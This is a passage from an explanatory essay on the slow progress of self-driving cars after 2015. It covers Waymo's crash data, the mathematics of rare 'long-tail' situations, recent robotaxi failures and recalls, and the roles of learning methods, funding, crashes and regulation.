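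The most recent data show no clear change. Waymo added about 100 million miles between its updates for December 2025 and June 2026. Injury crashes were about 15% less frequent on those miles than before, and airbag crashes were about 13% more frequent, but both differences could easily be chance. Waymo's count of serious crashes stayed at three, while human drivers would be expected to have another 20 or so over the added miles. This is encouraging, but Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and some reports on recent crashes may not have arrived.

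Crash rates may also stop falling while the software keeps improving. In the IIHS study, Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main cause of 10 of its 64 crashes. Avoiding all ten would have cut Waymo's crash rate by 16%. To reduce the rate much further, its cars would have to avoid more of the crashes that other people cause, which is sometimes impossible for a car waiting at a red light.

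## Why would the last few percent of conditions take so long?

Engineers who test a self-driving car usually find and fix its most common failures first. Most of the remaining failures then come from a long tail of rare situations, such as a parade that blocks the road or a police officer who waves traffic through a red light. To remove one such failure, engineers have to find the situation, work out why the car handled it badly, and change the software without making the car worse at something else. They have to do this many times, because the public accepts very few failures from a car with nobody at the wheel.

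The work gets harder as the car improves because the remaining faults are rarer. If a fault occurs once every 1,000 miles, engineers with a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a month will see it about 100 times a month. If it occurs once every ten million miles, they will see it about once every eight years. How much this slows progress depends on how quickly the remaining faults become rarer as engineers fix the more common ones.

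### The arithmetic of rare situations

Suppose engineers could list every kind of situation in which a new car fails, starting with the most common. Let the kth situation on the list cause this share of all failures:

p(k) = C · k^(−a)

Here a is a number above 1 that sets how quickly the shares shrink, and C is a constant that makes them add up to 1. If a is 2, the second situation is a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as common. Once engineers have fixed the K most common situations, the share of failures left is the sum of all the later terms, which is roughly

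R(K) ≈ C · K^(−(a−1)) / (a − 1)

To cut the remaining failures tenfold, engineers therefore need 10^(1/(a−1)) times as many fixes. That is 10 times as many if a is 2, and 100 times as many if a is 1.5.

| Situations fixed | Failures left if a = 2 | Failures left if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 0.8% |

If a is 1.5, a team that fixes 1,000 situations a year would eliminate 97.6% of the failures in its first year but need another 99 years to reduce the remaining 2.4% to 0.24%. If a is 2, a tenfold cut after the first year would take nine more years. An observer would see very fast progress followed by very slow progress, although the team worked at the same speed throughout.

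Rare situations also take longer to find. With a = 2, the 1,000th situation on the list is a hundred times rarer than the 100th, so cutting failures tenfold takes ten times as many fixes and about a hundred times as much driving to find what needs fixing. A growing fleet partly offsets this. Google's early test cars would probably have missed a situation that occurs once in ten million miles, but Waymo's fleet now encounters it about five times every three months. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in 2025 that every week or month the fleet encounters situations a human driver might see once in a lifetime.

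This formula shows that a long tail could cause a severe slowdown, but real driving may not follow it. The formula assumes that every situation needs its own fix. A small change in *a* also changes the predicted time from a decade to a century, and there seems to be no public estimate of *a*.

### One fix for many situations

Engineers make much more progress when one software change handles many situations. For example, a car that can recognise roadworks in general, not just one pattern of orange cones, may also cope with barrels, tape and a worker holding a sign.

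It isn't enough for each fix to cover a fixed number of situations. If every fix covers ten, the team needs only a tenth as many fixes, but with a = 2 it still has to multiply the total by ten for the next tenfold cut. The long tail stops slowing the work only if fixes cover more situations as those situations get rarer. Suppose each fix removes 1% of whatever failures remain. After n fixes, the share left is

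R(n) = 0.99^n

and every tenfold cut takes about 230 fixes, however rare the failures have become.

Industry figures interviewed by Tech Brew (2026) argued that newer systems can need less driving data. One of them, Olson, said that a company relying on "rote memorization" needs hundreds of millions of miles of data, while a system that can reason about how people behave needs much less. It is disputed whether today's software reasons this way.

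In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated an argument from an interview he gave in 2016. He had said that machine learning works well when the real world resembles the examples in the training data, so self-driving cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but poor at handling anything they had rarely seen. A person who has never driven up to a parade can work out that the road is full of people and that it's best to wait, but a car might be confused by the crowd. He also doubted that a system trained among Palo Alto's relaxed drivers would cope with New York's.

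Marcus thought that nearly every word still applied in 2023, though he conceded that rain and snow had become less of a problem. Days after California let Cruise and Waymo sell rides throughout San Francisco, a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete. Marcus took this as proof that new situations will always come up, however much data a company collects.

A car does not have to understand a new situation fully to handle it safely, though he is right that no training set will ever contain everything. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, according to the company's statement in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), and she had minor injuries. The software did not need an earlier example of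 that street or that SUV, because braking for a person who appears in front of the car carries over to new places. Waymo's spread to 15 metropolitan areas would also be hard to explain if its cars were only memorising streets.

The harder cases are those where a general response such as stopping is wrong, or where the car does not recognise that anything is unusual. Drago Anguelov, then Waymo's head of research, said in 2021 that getting machine learning to reliably handle cases with almost no examples was still an open research problem.

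### Does every nine cost the same?

Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate a nine, because it adds a nine to the success rate, as from 99% to 99.9%. Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the field's history was a "march of nines". In about 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was close. He now regards such a demonstration as only the first nine, and he thinks each later nine takes the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla achieved two or three nines in his five years there.

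Under Karpathy's rule, every nine takes the same amount of work, so a company that works at a constant rate would cut its failure rate by the same factor each year. Gaining two or three nines in five years would mean dividing the failure rate by about 2.5 to 4 each year. This happens when each fix removes a constant share of the remaining failures, so the rule in effect assumes that later fixes cover more and more situations.

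Seltz-Axmacher, the founder of Starsky Robotics, expected costs to keep rising exponentially. According to Gizmodo, he reasoned that the rarer a case is, the harder and more expensive it is for a machine to learn. Matching a human driver would take billions of dollars more and probably years of testing. As Skynet Today's *Last Week in AI News #57* put his argument, each small gain in performance needs exponentially more data. Seltz-Axmacher described the result as an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then flattens.

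The power law is a version of this view without a final plateau. With a = 2, each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the one before. IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* gives a steeper rule for statistical models in general, under which improving performance by a factor of k takes at least k² times as much data. A tenfold improvement would need a hundred times the data, which matches the power law with a = 1.5.

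The two men therefore predict different failure rates for a company whose effort stays constant. On Karpathy's view, miles per failure grow by the same factor every year. If the effort required rises as it does with a = 2, they grow by the same number of miles every year, so the factor shrinks. In a strict S-curve, improvement would eventually almost stop, and this would have to show up in miles per failure, not just in the percentage of successful trips.

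From 2015 to 2019, Waymo's miles per disengagement look more like they grew by a constant number each year than by a constant percentage, as we would expect if each further improvement cost more, although adding 2020 removes most of the difference between the two fits. The average gain from 2016 to 2020 was about 1.6-fold a year, or one nine (a tenfold improvement) every five years. That is half the speed of Karpathy's lower guess for Tesla. Waymo was probably also spending more each year, which would mean that its later improvements cost more than its earlier ones. Tesla's figure is only a recollection, and it describes driver assistance, where a company can still be making the early, easier improvements.

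Airbag crashes near Phoenix provide a check on how quickly it became harder to reduce failures. Their rate fell about fourfold between Waymo's tests in 2019 and its later driverless service, though the true figure could be as low as twofold. If Google and Waymo had made the same number of fixes every year since 2009, the total would have grown only about one and a half times between those two periods, and with a = 2, failures would have fallen by the same factor. So Waymo either made more fixes each year or made fixes that covered more situations.

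This record fits a rising cost for each added nine of reliability better than a constant one, but nothing in it looks like a plateau. Seltz-Axmacher seems to have been right that the remaining work would take years and billions of dollars. Waymo did that work, and its cars now crash less often than the average human driver. Nobody outside Waymo can measure that cost directly, because the company doesn't publish what it spends on its software and it moved to harder streets along the way.

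### Why ordinary driving teaches so little

Each further percent takes longer partly because of how neural networks learn. Liu and Feng (2022) describe this mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A neural network improves through many small adjustments. For each one, the training software calculates how every example in a batch would change the network, then averages the results. Most driving is uneventful, so most examples contain nothing that would make the car safer.

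Those uneventful examples do more than waste computing time, because each adds random noise to the average. Let ρ be the share of examples that bear on safety, and let σ² stand for the variance of the estimate, which measures how noisy it is. Liu and Feng prove that

σ²(all examples) ≥ σ²(critical examples only) / ρ

on the assumption that critical and uneventful examples are about equally noisy. If one example in a million is critical, leaving out the rest makes the estimate at least a million times less noisy. Averaging over more driving would also reduce the noise, but a company would need a million times as many examples to get the same result.

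One remedy is to train only on the critical examples, which requires somebody to decide which those are. Crashes alone are too rare, and the network also needs to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even a recording of a crash may consist mostly of ordinary driving before the danger began. Both overestimating and underestimating rare behaviour cause problems, because a car will hardly move if it expects every pedestrian to jump into the road, and will eventually hit somebody if it never expects one to.

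Liu and Feng's theorem explains why total mileage is a poor measure of progress. A company that gets better at picking out or simulating critical events needs less driving for the same gain, so the theorem does not set a minimum mileage for each additional nine of reliability. Liu and Feng also wrote in 2022 that self-driving cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo's later crash record suggests that the problem they describe is hard but solvable.

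### What the cars met in 2025 and 2026

Recent failures show how long it takes to handle rare conditions. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a newsletter article, argues that a company needs two responses to each failure, an operational one to control the risk and an engineering one to remove the cause. The two responses have taken very different amounts of time.

**School buses.** Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. Cameras on buses in Austin recorded Waymo's cars repeatedly breaking this law from the start of the school year in August 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, describes cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then setting off again too early. It also mentions features that keep the cars from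 getting in the way of priority vehicles, and these may have contributed to the error.

According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software released on or after 20 August and before 5 November. An update therefore appears to have made the cars worse at handling school buses while improving them in other ways. The update may not explain all the violations, since Atlanta's schools counted nine, dating back to May.

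Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November, less than three months after the August release. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo told regulators the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers. By late January, Austin had recorded at least four more violations, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

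One violation after the update was a human error. On 12 January, a Waymo with nobody in it stopped for a school bus in Austin, ahead of all the other traffic, and sent remote staff a query about whether the bus's signals were on. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from federal accident investigators (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car's software had detected the danger but then acted on a wrong answer, so better bus recognition alone would not have prevented the violation.

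In November 2026 the regulator began reviewing whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If the violations also stopped then, the fix took about seven months from the August release.

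Handling 99% or even 99.9% of school bus encounters correctly is not enough for the public. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses every week. If they met 3,000 and handled 99.9% of them correctly, they would still break the law three times a week. Waymo said in January 2026 that none of its violations in Austin had led to a collision, and praised the school district for reducing violations by human drivers, which had once exceeded 10,000 a year. The district still asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused.

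On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out the traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said afterwards that they had crossed thousands of such junctions that day. But some cars stopped to request confirmation from remote staff, who fell behind because so many requests came at once. Cars waiting in the road added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening, resumed it the next day, and within days announced an update to give cars information about power failures so that they would cross dark junctions with less delay.

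One dark traffic light is easy to handle with remote help, but hundreds at once are much harder, and the average number of failures per mile does not capture the difference. Marcus described an earlier example from August 2023, when about ten driverless cars in San Francisco lost contact with their remote staff and stalled in a busy street.

**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove onto a flooded stretch of road at reduced speed, according to The Next Web (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) attributes this to software that could slow a car for a flooded lane on a faster road without stopping it. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps the same day, but NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still under development. Even with these limits, Waymo had to pause service in Texas and Georgia in May because of flooded streets.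 Standing water is difficult for a car because it must judge the depth, which may not be visible from the surface.

In May 2026 a passenger posted a video from a Waymo that, he wrote, had "blasted through cones" and swerved round large trucks (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reported that several cars had entered motorway sections closed for construction, some because they did not recognise the construction zone and others to avoid another hazard. Waymo stopped using motorways but kept driving on ordinary streets.

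On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall, and the cars began receiving new software eight days later. According to NHTSA, the update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Cars returned to motorways from 25 June and passengers from 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) noted that passengers needed Waymo's approval for motorway rides. The pause lasted about ten weeks, most of it spent on testing and a gradual return. Fifteen weeks later, California barred Waymo from the state's motorways because several cars had again entered a construction zone.

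There is no comparable date for a fix to Waymo's driving in snow, because the company has mostly avoided carrying passengers in it. Snow hides lane markings, lengthens braking distances and changes the shape of the road's edge, so it affects almost every part of the system at once. Waymo still described snow as a challenge in October 2025. It has since opened in Denver, where a winter of public service would provide the first substantial evidence of how well its cars handle snow.

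In these cases, engineers could restrict the service within a day and write new software within days or months. It took much longer to find out whether the software worked in the next version of the same condition. The category "construction zones" includes many rare variations, and Waymo's update evidently covered only some of them.

### A few percent of what?

People who talk about the last few percent rarely say what the percentage measures. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote assistance about once every 206 miles. If each stop affected a tenth of a mile, they would be driving about 99.95% of their miles without help. But Waymo serves only about 1,600 square miles, less than 0.05% of the land in the United States.

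A percentage of situations is even harder to define. In the example with a = 1.5, engineers who have fixed 1,000 situations have removed 97.6% of the failures, yet the list of situations they have not fixed is endless. Counting situations also requires deciding whether a lane marked off with cones and one marked off with barrels are the same kind. The same car could therefore count as 99.95% finished or barely started, depending on the unit used.

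The remaining work also depends on which conditions a company's cars must handle. Waymo can avoid snow, motorways or a difficult district because it can identify them from a forecast or map before a trip begins, but it cannot exclude school buses or sudden power failures, which come up during ordinary rides. A robotaxi service can therefore grow for years without handling some very common conditions, while a rare one on its existing streets may force it to stop.

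Karpathy has a more demanding goal. He told Patel that by "self-driving" he usually means cars driving themselves at such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. Waymo can carry passengers in Phoenix indefinitely without driving in snow, but a car that replaced its owner's licence in Toronto would have to handle snow every winter.

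## What else set the pace after 2015?

The long tail of rare conditions can explain why later improvements took more work than earlier ones, but other factors may also have set the pace. Engineers may have lacked the right methods until recently. Companies may have held back cars that were ready, run short of money or waited for permits. These explanations predict different sequences of events, so the dates can help tell them apart.

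### From written rules to learned ones

Neural networks gradually took over from rules that engineers wrote by hand. They first recognised objects, then predicted what other road users would do, and only later helped choose the car's own path. If methods set the pace, cars should have improved slowly under the hand-written rules and faster once networks took over.

By May 2018 Waymo was using neural networks for all three tasks, but recognising objects was still the most mature use, according to Waymo's *Google I/O Recap* (2018). Smithsonian Magazine reported that the company had stopped trying to write an if-then rule for everything a car might meet. Dolgov said its software could instead "generalize what those rules should be". For example, a network trained on recorded traffic can learn that a driver who slows down and drifts towards the centre line will probably turn left, even if no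 engineer has thought of that rule.

Planning was harder to learn. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, December 2018) described a network that Waymo had trained to copy expert drivers. It received a simplified overhead picture of the road, with other road users drawn as boxes, and produced a path for the car to follow. Even after training on 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving, it drove badly. On a narrow street, it could get stuck behind or hit a parked car.

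Copying an expert driver fails because small errors accumulate. If the car drifts slightly out of its lane, it reaches a position the expert was never in, so it has no example to follow and may drift further. The network could also learn the wrong lesson from a good example. Expert drivers are already slowing down as they approach a stop sign, so a network given the car's recent speed may learn to stop only when the car is already slowing, and then never start to slow when it drives by itself.

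To prevent this, the researchers hid the car's past motion in half of the examples. They also shifted the car by up to half a metre in some examples, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and added a smooth path back to where the expert had gone. Because the experts had never crashed, the researchers added a penalty for collisions:

L = (1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y)

Here W and H are the width and height of the picture, B is the predicted probability that the car will cover the point (x, y), and O is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. The penalty grows as the car's predicted position overlaps more with another road user's. With these changes, the network drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. Bansal and colleagues still expected merging and similar manoeuvres to need reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error.

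Their result is evidence that methods limited progress in 2018, since many examples were not enough without better training. By August 2023, Waymo (2023) was calling its system "ML-primary", meaning that it relied mainly on machine learning. It reported that its fleet had been available 99.4% of the time during a very stormy Californian winter, which it said would have been impossible a year earlier. That figure measures availability rather than driving skill, but a fleet that couldn't drive in heavy rain would have been available much less.

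### What end-to-end driving means

In an older self-driving system, one program recognises objects and passes a short description of each to the next program. Engineers choose what the description contains, perhaps an object's type, its speed and whether its indicator is on. If a cyclist glances over her shoulder before turning and the description doesn't include glances, the program that plans the car's movements cannot use that clue.

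During training, an end-to-end system compares the car's planned path with a better one and sends the error back through every part of the network. The part that recognises objects therefore learns to pass on whatever helps the car drive well. Some people use "end-to-end" more narrowly for a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, calls the term "increasingly overloaded".

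Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, and Tesla both promote using a single large neural network, and Tesla replaced its older code with one around 2023. Waymo also trains its system end to end, though it keeps separate parts. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites this to dispute the claim, often made by Tesla's supporters, that Waymo is stuck with hand-written rules.

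Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the parts of the company's driving system. One network quickly locates objects by combining data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A slower model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For instance, it can prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. A third network uses the output of both to predict traffic and propose a path, and a separate program checks that path before the car follows it. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to copy them.

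Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo had tried systems without such checks and found they could not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. He added that the largest AI models still produce made-up answers, and a car can't undo a mistake the way a user can reload a chatbot's answer. Axios noted that Waymo benefits from this argument because its main advantage over newer rivals is its years of testing. The disagreement may also be smaller than the marketing suggests, since Understanding AI found that Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", which sounds rather like one of Waymo's separate parts.

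### What simulation adds

Engineers can replay a recording of a dangerous moment to see what new software would do. But in a simple replay, the other drivers do what they did before. If the new software brakes earlier, the recorded car behind won't react and may drive through it. In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users react, so engineers can test the consequences of the software's actions. They can also train the software there by reinforcement learning, which would be far too dangerous on a street.

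In 2018 Waymo was already simulating the equivalent of 25,000 cars driving around the clock. Simulators can now invent much more. Waymo (2026) announced a model that generates camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way. The model learned what such things look like from a very large collection of ordinary videos. An engineer can create a test by describing a scene in words or using someone's dashcam video.

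Invented scenes help with events so rare that a fleet may wait years to encounter one, but they are useful only if they are accurate where it matters. The scenes Waymo showed in February 2026 included a suburban street deep under floodwater. In April an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. A car doesn't learn to judge the depth of a particular stretch of water from a picture of a flood, and engineers still have to decide how the car should respond.

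### Does more training make better drivers?

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-driving software improves predictably with more data and computing, as language models do. They trained 84 models using 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The largest model was about 130 times the size of the smallest. Each model received five seconds of traffic data and predicted the movements of eight road users over the next eleven seconds.

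The researchers measured error by how little probability a model gave to what the road users actually did. For the best model at each level of computing C, the error followed

L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

where a is a positive constant, b is negative, and L∞ is the error that remains however much computing the researchers add. Some error has to remain, because nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do. The rest shrinks by the same factor each time computing increases tenfold. If b were −0.1, for example, a tenfold increase would remove about 21% of the reducible error, and removing half would take about a thousand times as much computing.

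With ten times as much computing, the best driving model was about 4.3 times as large and needed about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, it was around 50 times smaller than the best language model. The smaller size helps because a car's computer has to respond within a fraction of a second. The researchers suggest that driving needs so many examples partly because most of them show something dull, such as going straight.

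Data on the surrounding traffic was useful too. Models trained only on the movements of other road users could also predict how the Waymo car would move. Ten miles of observing other road users were about as useful as two or three miles of a safety driver's own driving.

A model that predicts well may still drive badly, as ChauffeurNet had shown. So Baniodeh and colleagues also tested their models in 30-second closed-loop driving simulations. They counted a run as a failure if the car crashed or travelled much farther or less far than a human driver had in the same situation. Models trained with more computation failed less often. This result matters most because earlier researchers had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving.

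But the researchers warned that they had tested too narrow a range of computing to establish a power law for driving failures. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) went further and presented the result as evidence that more data and computing can improve cars in the real world. That is plausible, but the study tested the cars only in simulation. Its failure count also includes driving too slowly, so it is not a crash rate.

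These results are evidence against a plateau in learned driving by 2025, but they fit the complaint that progress keeps getting more expensive. If the formula holds, a company has to multiply its computing by the same factor for each further gain. A company that trains with a constant amount of computing will stop improving unless it finds better methods.

### Have new methods caused the gains since 2023?

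In *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, Oreskovic (2022) summarised the argument that self-driving cars would stay in testing until a breakthrough gave computers something like human reasoning. Ten months later, California allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

The newest methods came too late to explain that step. Waymo was driving in San Francisco without anyone at the wheel in 2022. In 2024 it published a paper on EMMA, a driving model built on Gemini, but described the model as a research prototype that judged positions poorly and needed a lot of computing power. Waymo first described the related model in its commercial cars in December 2025, long after its service had begun to grow quickly. It may have been using that model for some time before then, but probably not in 2022.

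Learned prediction and planning fit the dates better. Waymo was developing them in 2018 and relied on them by 2023. Over the same period, its cars went from driving in the suburbs of Phoenix to driving in the centre of San Francisco. Waymo hasn't published how its cars would drive without each new part, so outsiders can't tell precisely how much each one contributed.

Other parts of the design are much older. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) still recommends cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps. Google was already using all of these in 2010, and the sensors would probably be familiar to an engineer from the 2007 races. The software has changed more. Waymo now uses a few large neural networks instead of many small ones, and it treats the map as one more source of information.

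Tesla's experience is partial evidence that new methods, such as large networks, and a great deal of data are not enough. According to Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Tesla had collected over a billion miles of data from its customers' cars by 2019, while Waymo had about 10 million. Yet Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with an employee in each car, almost five years after Waymo had opened in Phoenix without one.

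Tesla also relies on cameras alone, which complicates the comparison. Miller describes two fatal crashes, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, failed to detect a white lorry crossing against a bright sky. In 2024 federal regulators began investigating Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust. Tesla's later start could therefore be due to its sensors as much as its software. Its arrival in 2025 and 2026, soon after it replaced its older code, is some evidence that the new methods helped.

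The gains since 2023 most likely came from replacing hand-written parts with learned ones over several years, while refining the sensors, maps and testing Waymo already had. This fits gradual improvement better than a long stall followed by a breakthrough.

### The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco

Companies might also have been too cautious to use cars that were already good enough. If so, a serious crash should have slowed the whole field, and companies should have found little to fix during long periods of testing.

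On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it ignored her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

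Uber stopped testing, and Arizona's governor barred it from resuming in the state. Uber returned to public roads on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December and sold its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora, two years later. Toyota, Nvidia and other companies also suspended their tests, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo continued, and by October 2020 it had opened its driverless service to the public in the same metropolitan area.

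On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars were unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting what they could do. The department also said its officials had not seen video of the dragging when they first met with the company. Cruise then stopped running driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it admitted sending federal regulators a false report about the crash. Cruise's driverless service never reopened to the public.

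Cruise's crash in October 2023 did not slow every company. Waymo's paid rides rose tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026. But Cruise's closure removed Waymo's largest American competitor, so there were probably fewer robotaxis in 2025 than there would otherwise have been.

Both crashes also revealed technical failures. Uber's car could not keep track of a person with a bicycle for five seconds, and Cruise's could not tell that someone was underneath it. These failures gave the companies good reason to be cautious, so their caution is hard to separate from the cars' lack of ability.

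Waymo's slow start in Phoenix is a better test, because no crash forced it to wait. It tested cars there without a driver from 2017 but didn't offer driverless rides to the public until 2020. Limited crash data for 2019 suggest its cars were already about as safe without human backup as the average driver nearby, so it could perhaps have opened a year earlier. Caution therefore seems to have delayed Waymo by a year or two at most.

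### Did the money run out?

Companies put far more people and money into self-driving cars after 2015. Cruise had about 40 employees when General Motors bought it in 2016 and roughly 3,800 by autumn 2023, an average growth of more than 80% a year. General Motors lost about $1.2 billion on Cruise in 2021 and $1.9 billion in 2022. Ford promised Argo AI $1 billion in 2017, and Volkswagen later agreed to contribute money and assets worth $2.6 billion. Waymo took its first outside investment, $2.25 billion, in March 2020 and raised $16 billion in February 2026.

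On a logarithmic scale, Cruise's gain in miles per disengagement in 2019 was little more than half its gain in 2018. The company was still hiring quickly, so its progress per employee fell sharply. Waymo doesn't publish its spending, but its average yearly gain from 2016 to 2020 was also well below the gain it reported for 2016. If its budget grew, each dollar bought less progress than before.

But total spending overstates how hard it was to build one good system. Dozens of companies were solving the same problems separately, and each paid for similar software, maps and test fleets. The total also includes cars, and even a company with better software had to pay for every car it added. Miller reports that the sensors on Boss, the winner of the 2007 race, cost more than $250,000. Even in 2019, a Waymo might carry more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers.

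The pandemic hit the industry at a bad time. Cruise reportedly laid off nearly 8% of its staff in May 2020 (Vanian, 2020, *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump*). Austin Russell, whose company Luminar made lidar, told Vanian that the industry had severely underestimated the technology's cost, but that progress had not stalled. Waymo's test mileage in California fell by more than half in 2020, but by 2021 it was well above its pre-pandemic level.

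The lost testing probably delayed some work by months, but Cruise had already missed its goal of launching a robotaxi service by the end of 2019, and Waymo still opened in Phoenix in October 2020.

The fall in investment in 2022 lasted longer. Oreskovic reported that by October, fourteen recently listed self-driving companies had lost an average of 81% of their value. The truck software company Embark had lost 97%. Argo AI closed that month. It had begun running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin only five months earlier, so stalled progress was not why its owners gave up. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive said profitable driverless cars were still a long way off.

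General Motors came to a similar conclusion about Cruise and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion and with the cost of building a large fleet still ahead. Waymo was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week at the time. The shortage of money led some companies to quit, but it did not stop Waymo, the leader, whose parent company could afford to wait.

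### Did the law hold back cars that were ready?

Some people argue that Waymo had essentially solved self-driving sometime between 2021 and 2024, and that regulation and fear of lawsuits kept the cars off the road. If so, driverless service should have started first in the states with the most permissive laws, and soon after those laws allowed it. The table compares three states.

| State | Rules for driverless cars take effect | Driverless service for the public begins | Gap |
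|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2017 | December 2022 | about 5 years |
| Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020 | about 2½ years |
| California | April 2018 | 2022 | about 4 years |

State law can't explain why driverless service came late to Texas, which had the fewest legal barriers. Its 2017 law allowed cars with nobody inside if they were insured, had a device to record crashes and could obey traffic law, and it stopped cities from adding their own rules. Google had given Steve Mahan his ride in Austin two years before that law took effect, but no company offered driverless rides to the public in Texas until Cruise did in late 2022. Waymo did not open in Austin until March 2025.

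Arizona was nearly as open. Its governor invited companies to test there in 2015, and Waymo was driving cars with no one at the wheel in 2017, before the state had issued detailed rules. Waymo spent most of the next three years on its own testing rather than waiting for a permit.

California was stricter, because a company needed separate approvals to test without a driver, to carry passengers and to charge them. Even there, the law did not always hold companies back. Waymo received the state's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018 but didn't run cars in San Francisco without a driver until 2022. Regulation mattered more after that. Cruise had to limit its paid service to certain hours and parts of the city for more than a year, until the state approved service at all hours in August 2023.

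Comparing states is less useful for judging the effect of liability, because a company can be sued in any of them. A robotaxi company's expected liability per mile is the number of crashes it is responsible for per mile, multiplied by their average cost. A jury may award more against a large company than against an ordinary driver, so a robotaxi could be safer than a person and still cost more to insure. Liability could therefore delay the launch of a car that was already good enough by other standards.

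The growth in rides did not follow any major reform of American liability law. Waymo accepted the risk of lawsuits in Phoenix in 2020, and later in a growing number of cities, under much the same law. Legal risk also depends on the number of crashes, which did change. If companies avoid snow because their cars would crash too often and lead to lawsuits, the legal risk is real, but it exists because the cars can't yet drive well enough in snow.

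Regulation has held companies back in some places and with some vehicles. In 2025 New York still required a person at the wheel, which helps explain why Waymo has no driverless service there. Cruise needed an exemption from federal safety standards to use the Origin, a vehicle with no steering wheel. General Motors applied for the exemption in 2022 and abandoned the vehicle in 2024, partly because it did not know whether regulators would approve it. Cruise could still use ordinary cars with steering wheels, so the lack of an exemption affected its costs and plans more than its ability to drive.

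Permits mattered more as the cars improved, because a company that can't yet remove the driver has little use for permission to do so. A regulator can also stop a service that is already carrying passengers, as California did when it barred Waymo from the state's motorways. But that decision followed a failure of the technology, since Waymo's cars had again driven into a construction zone.

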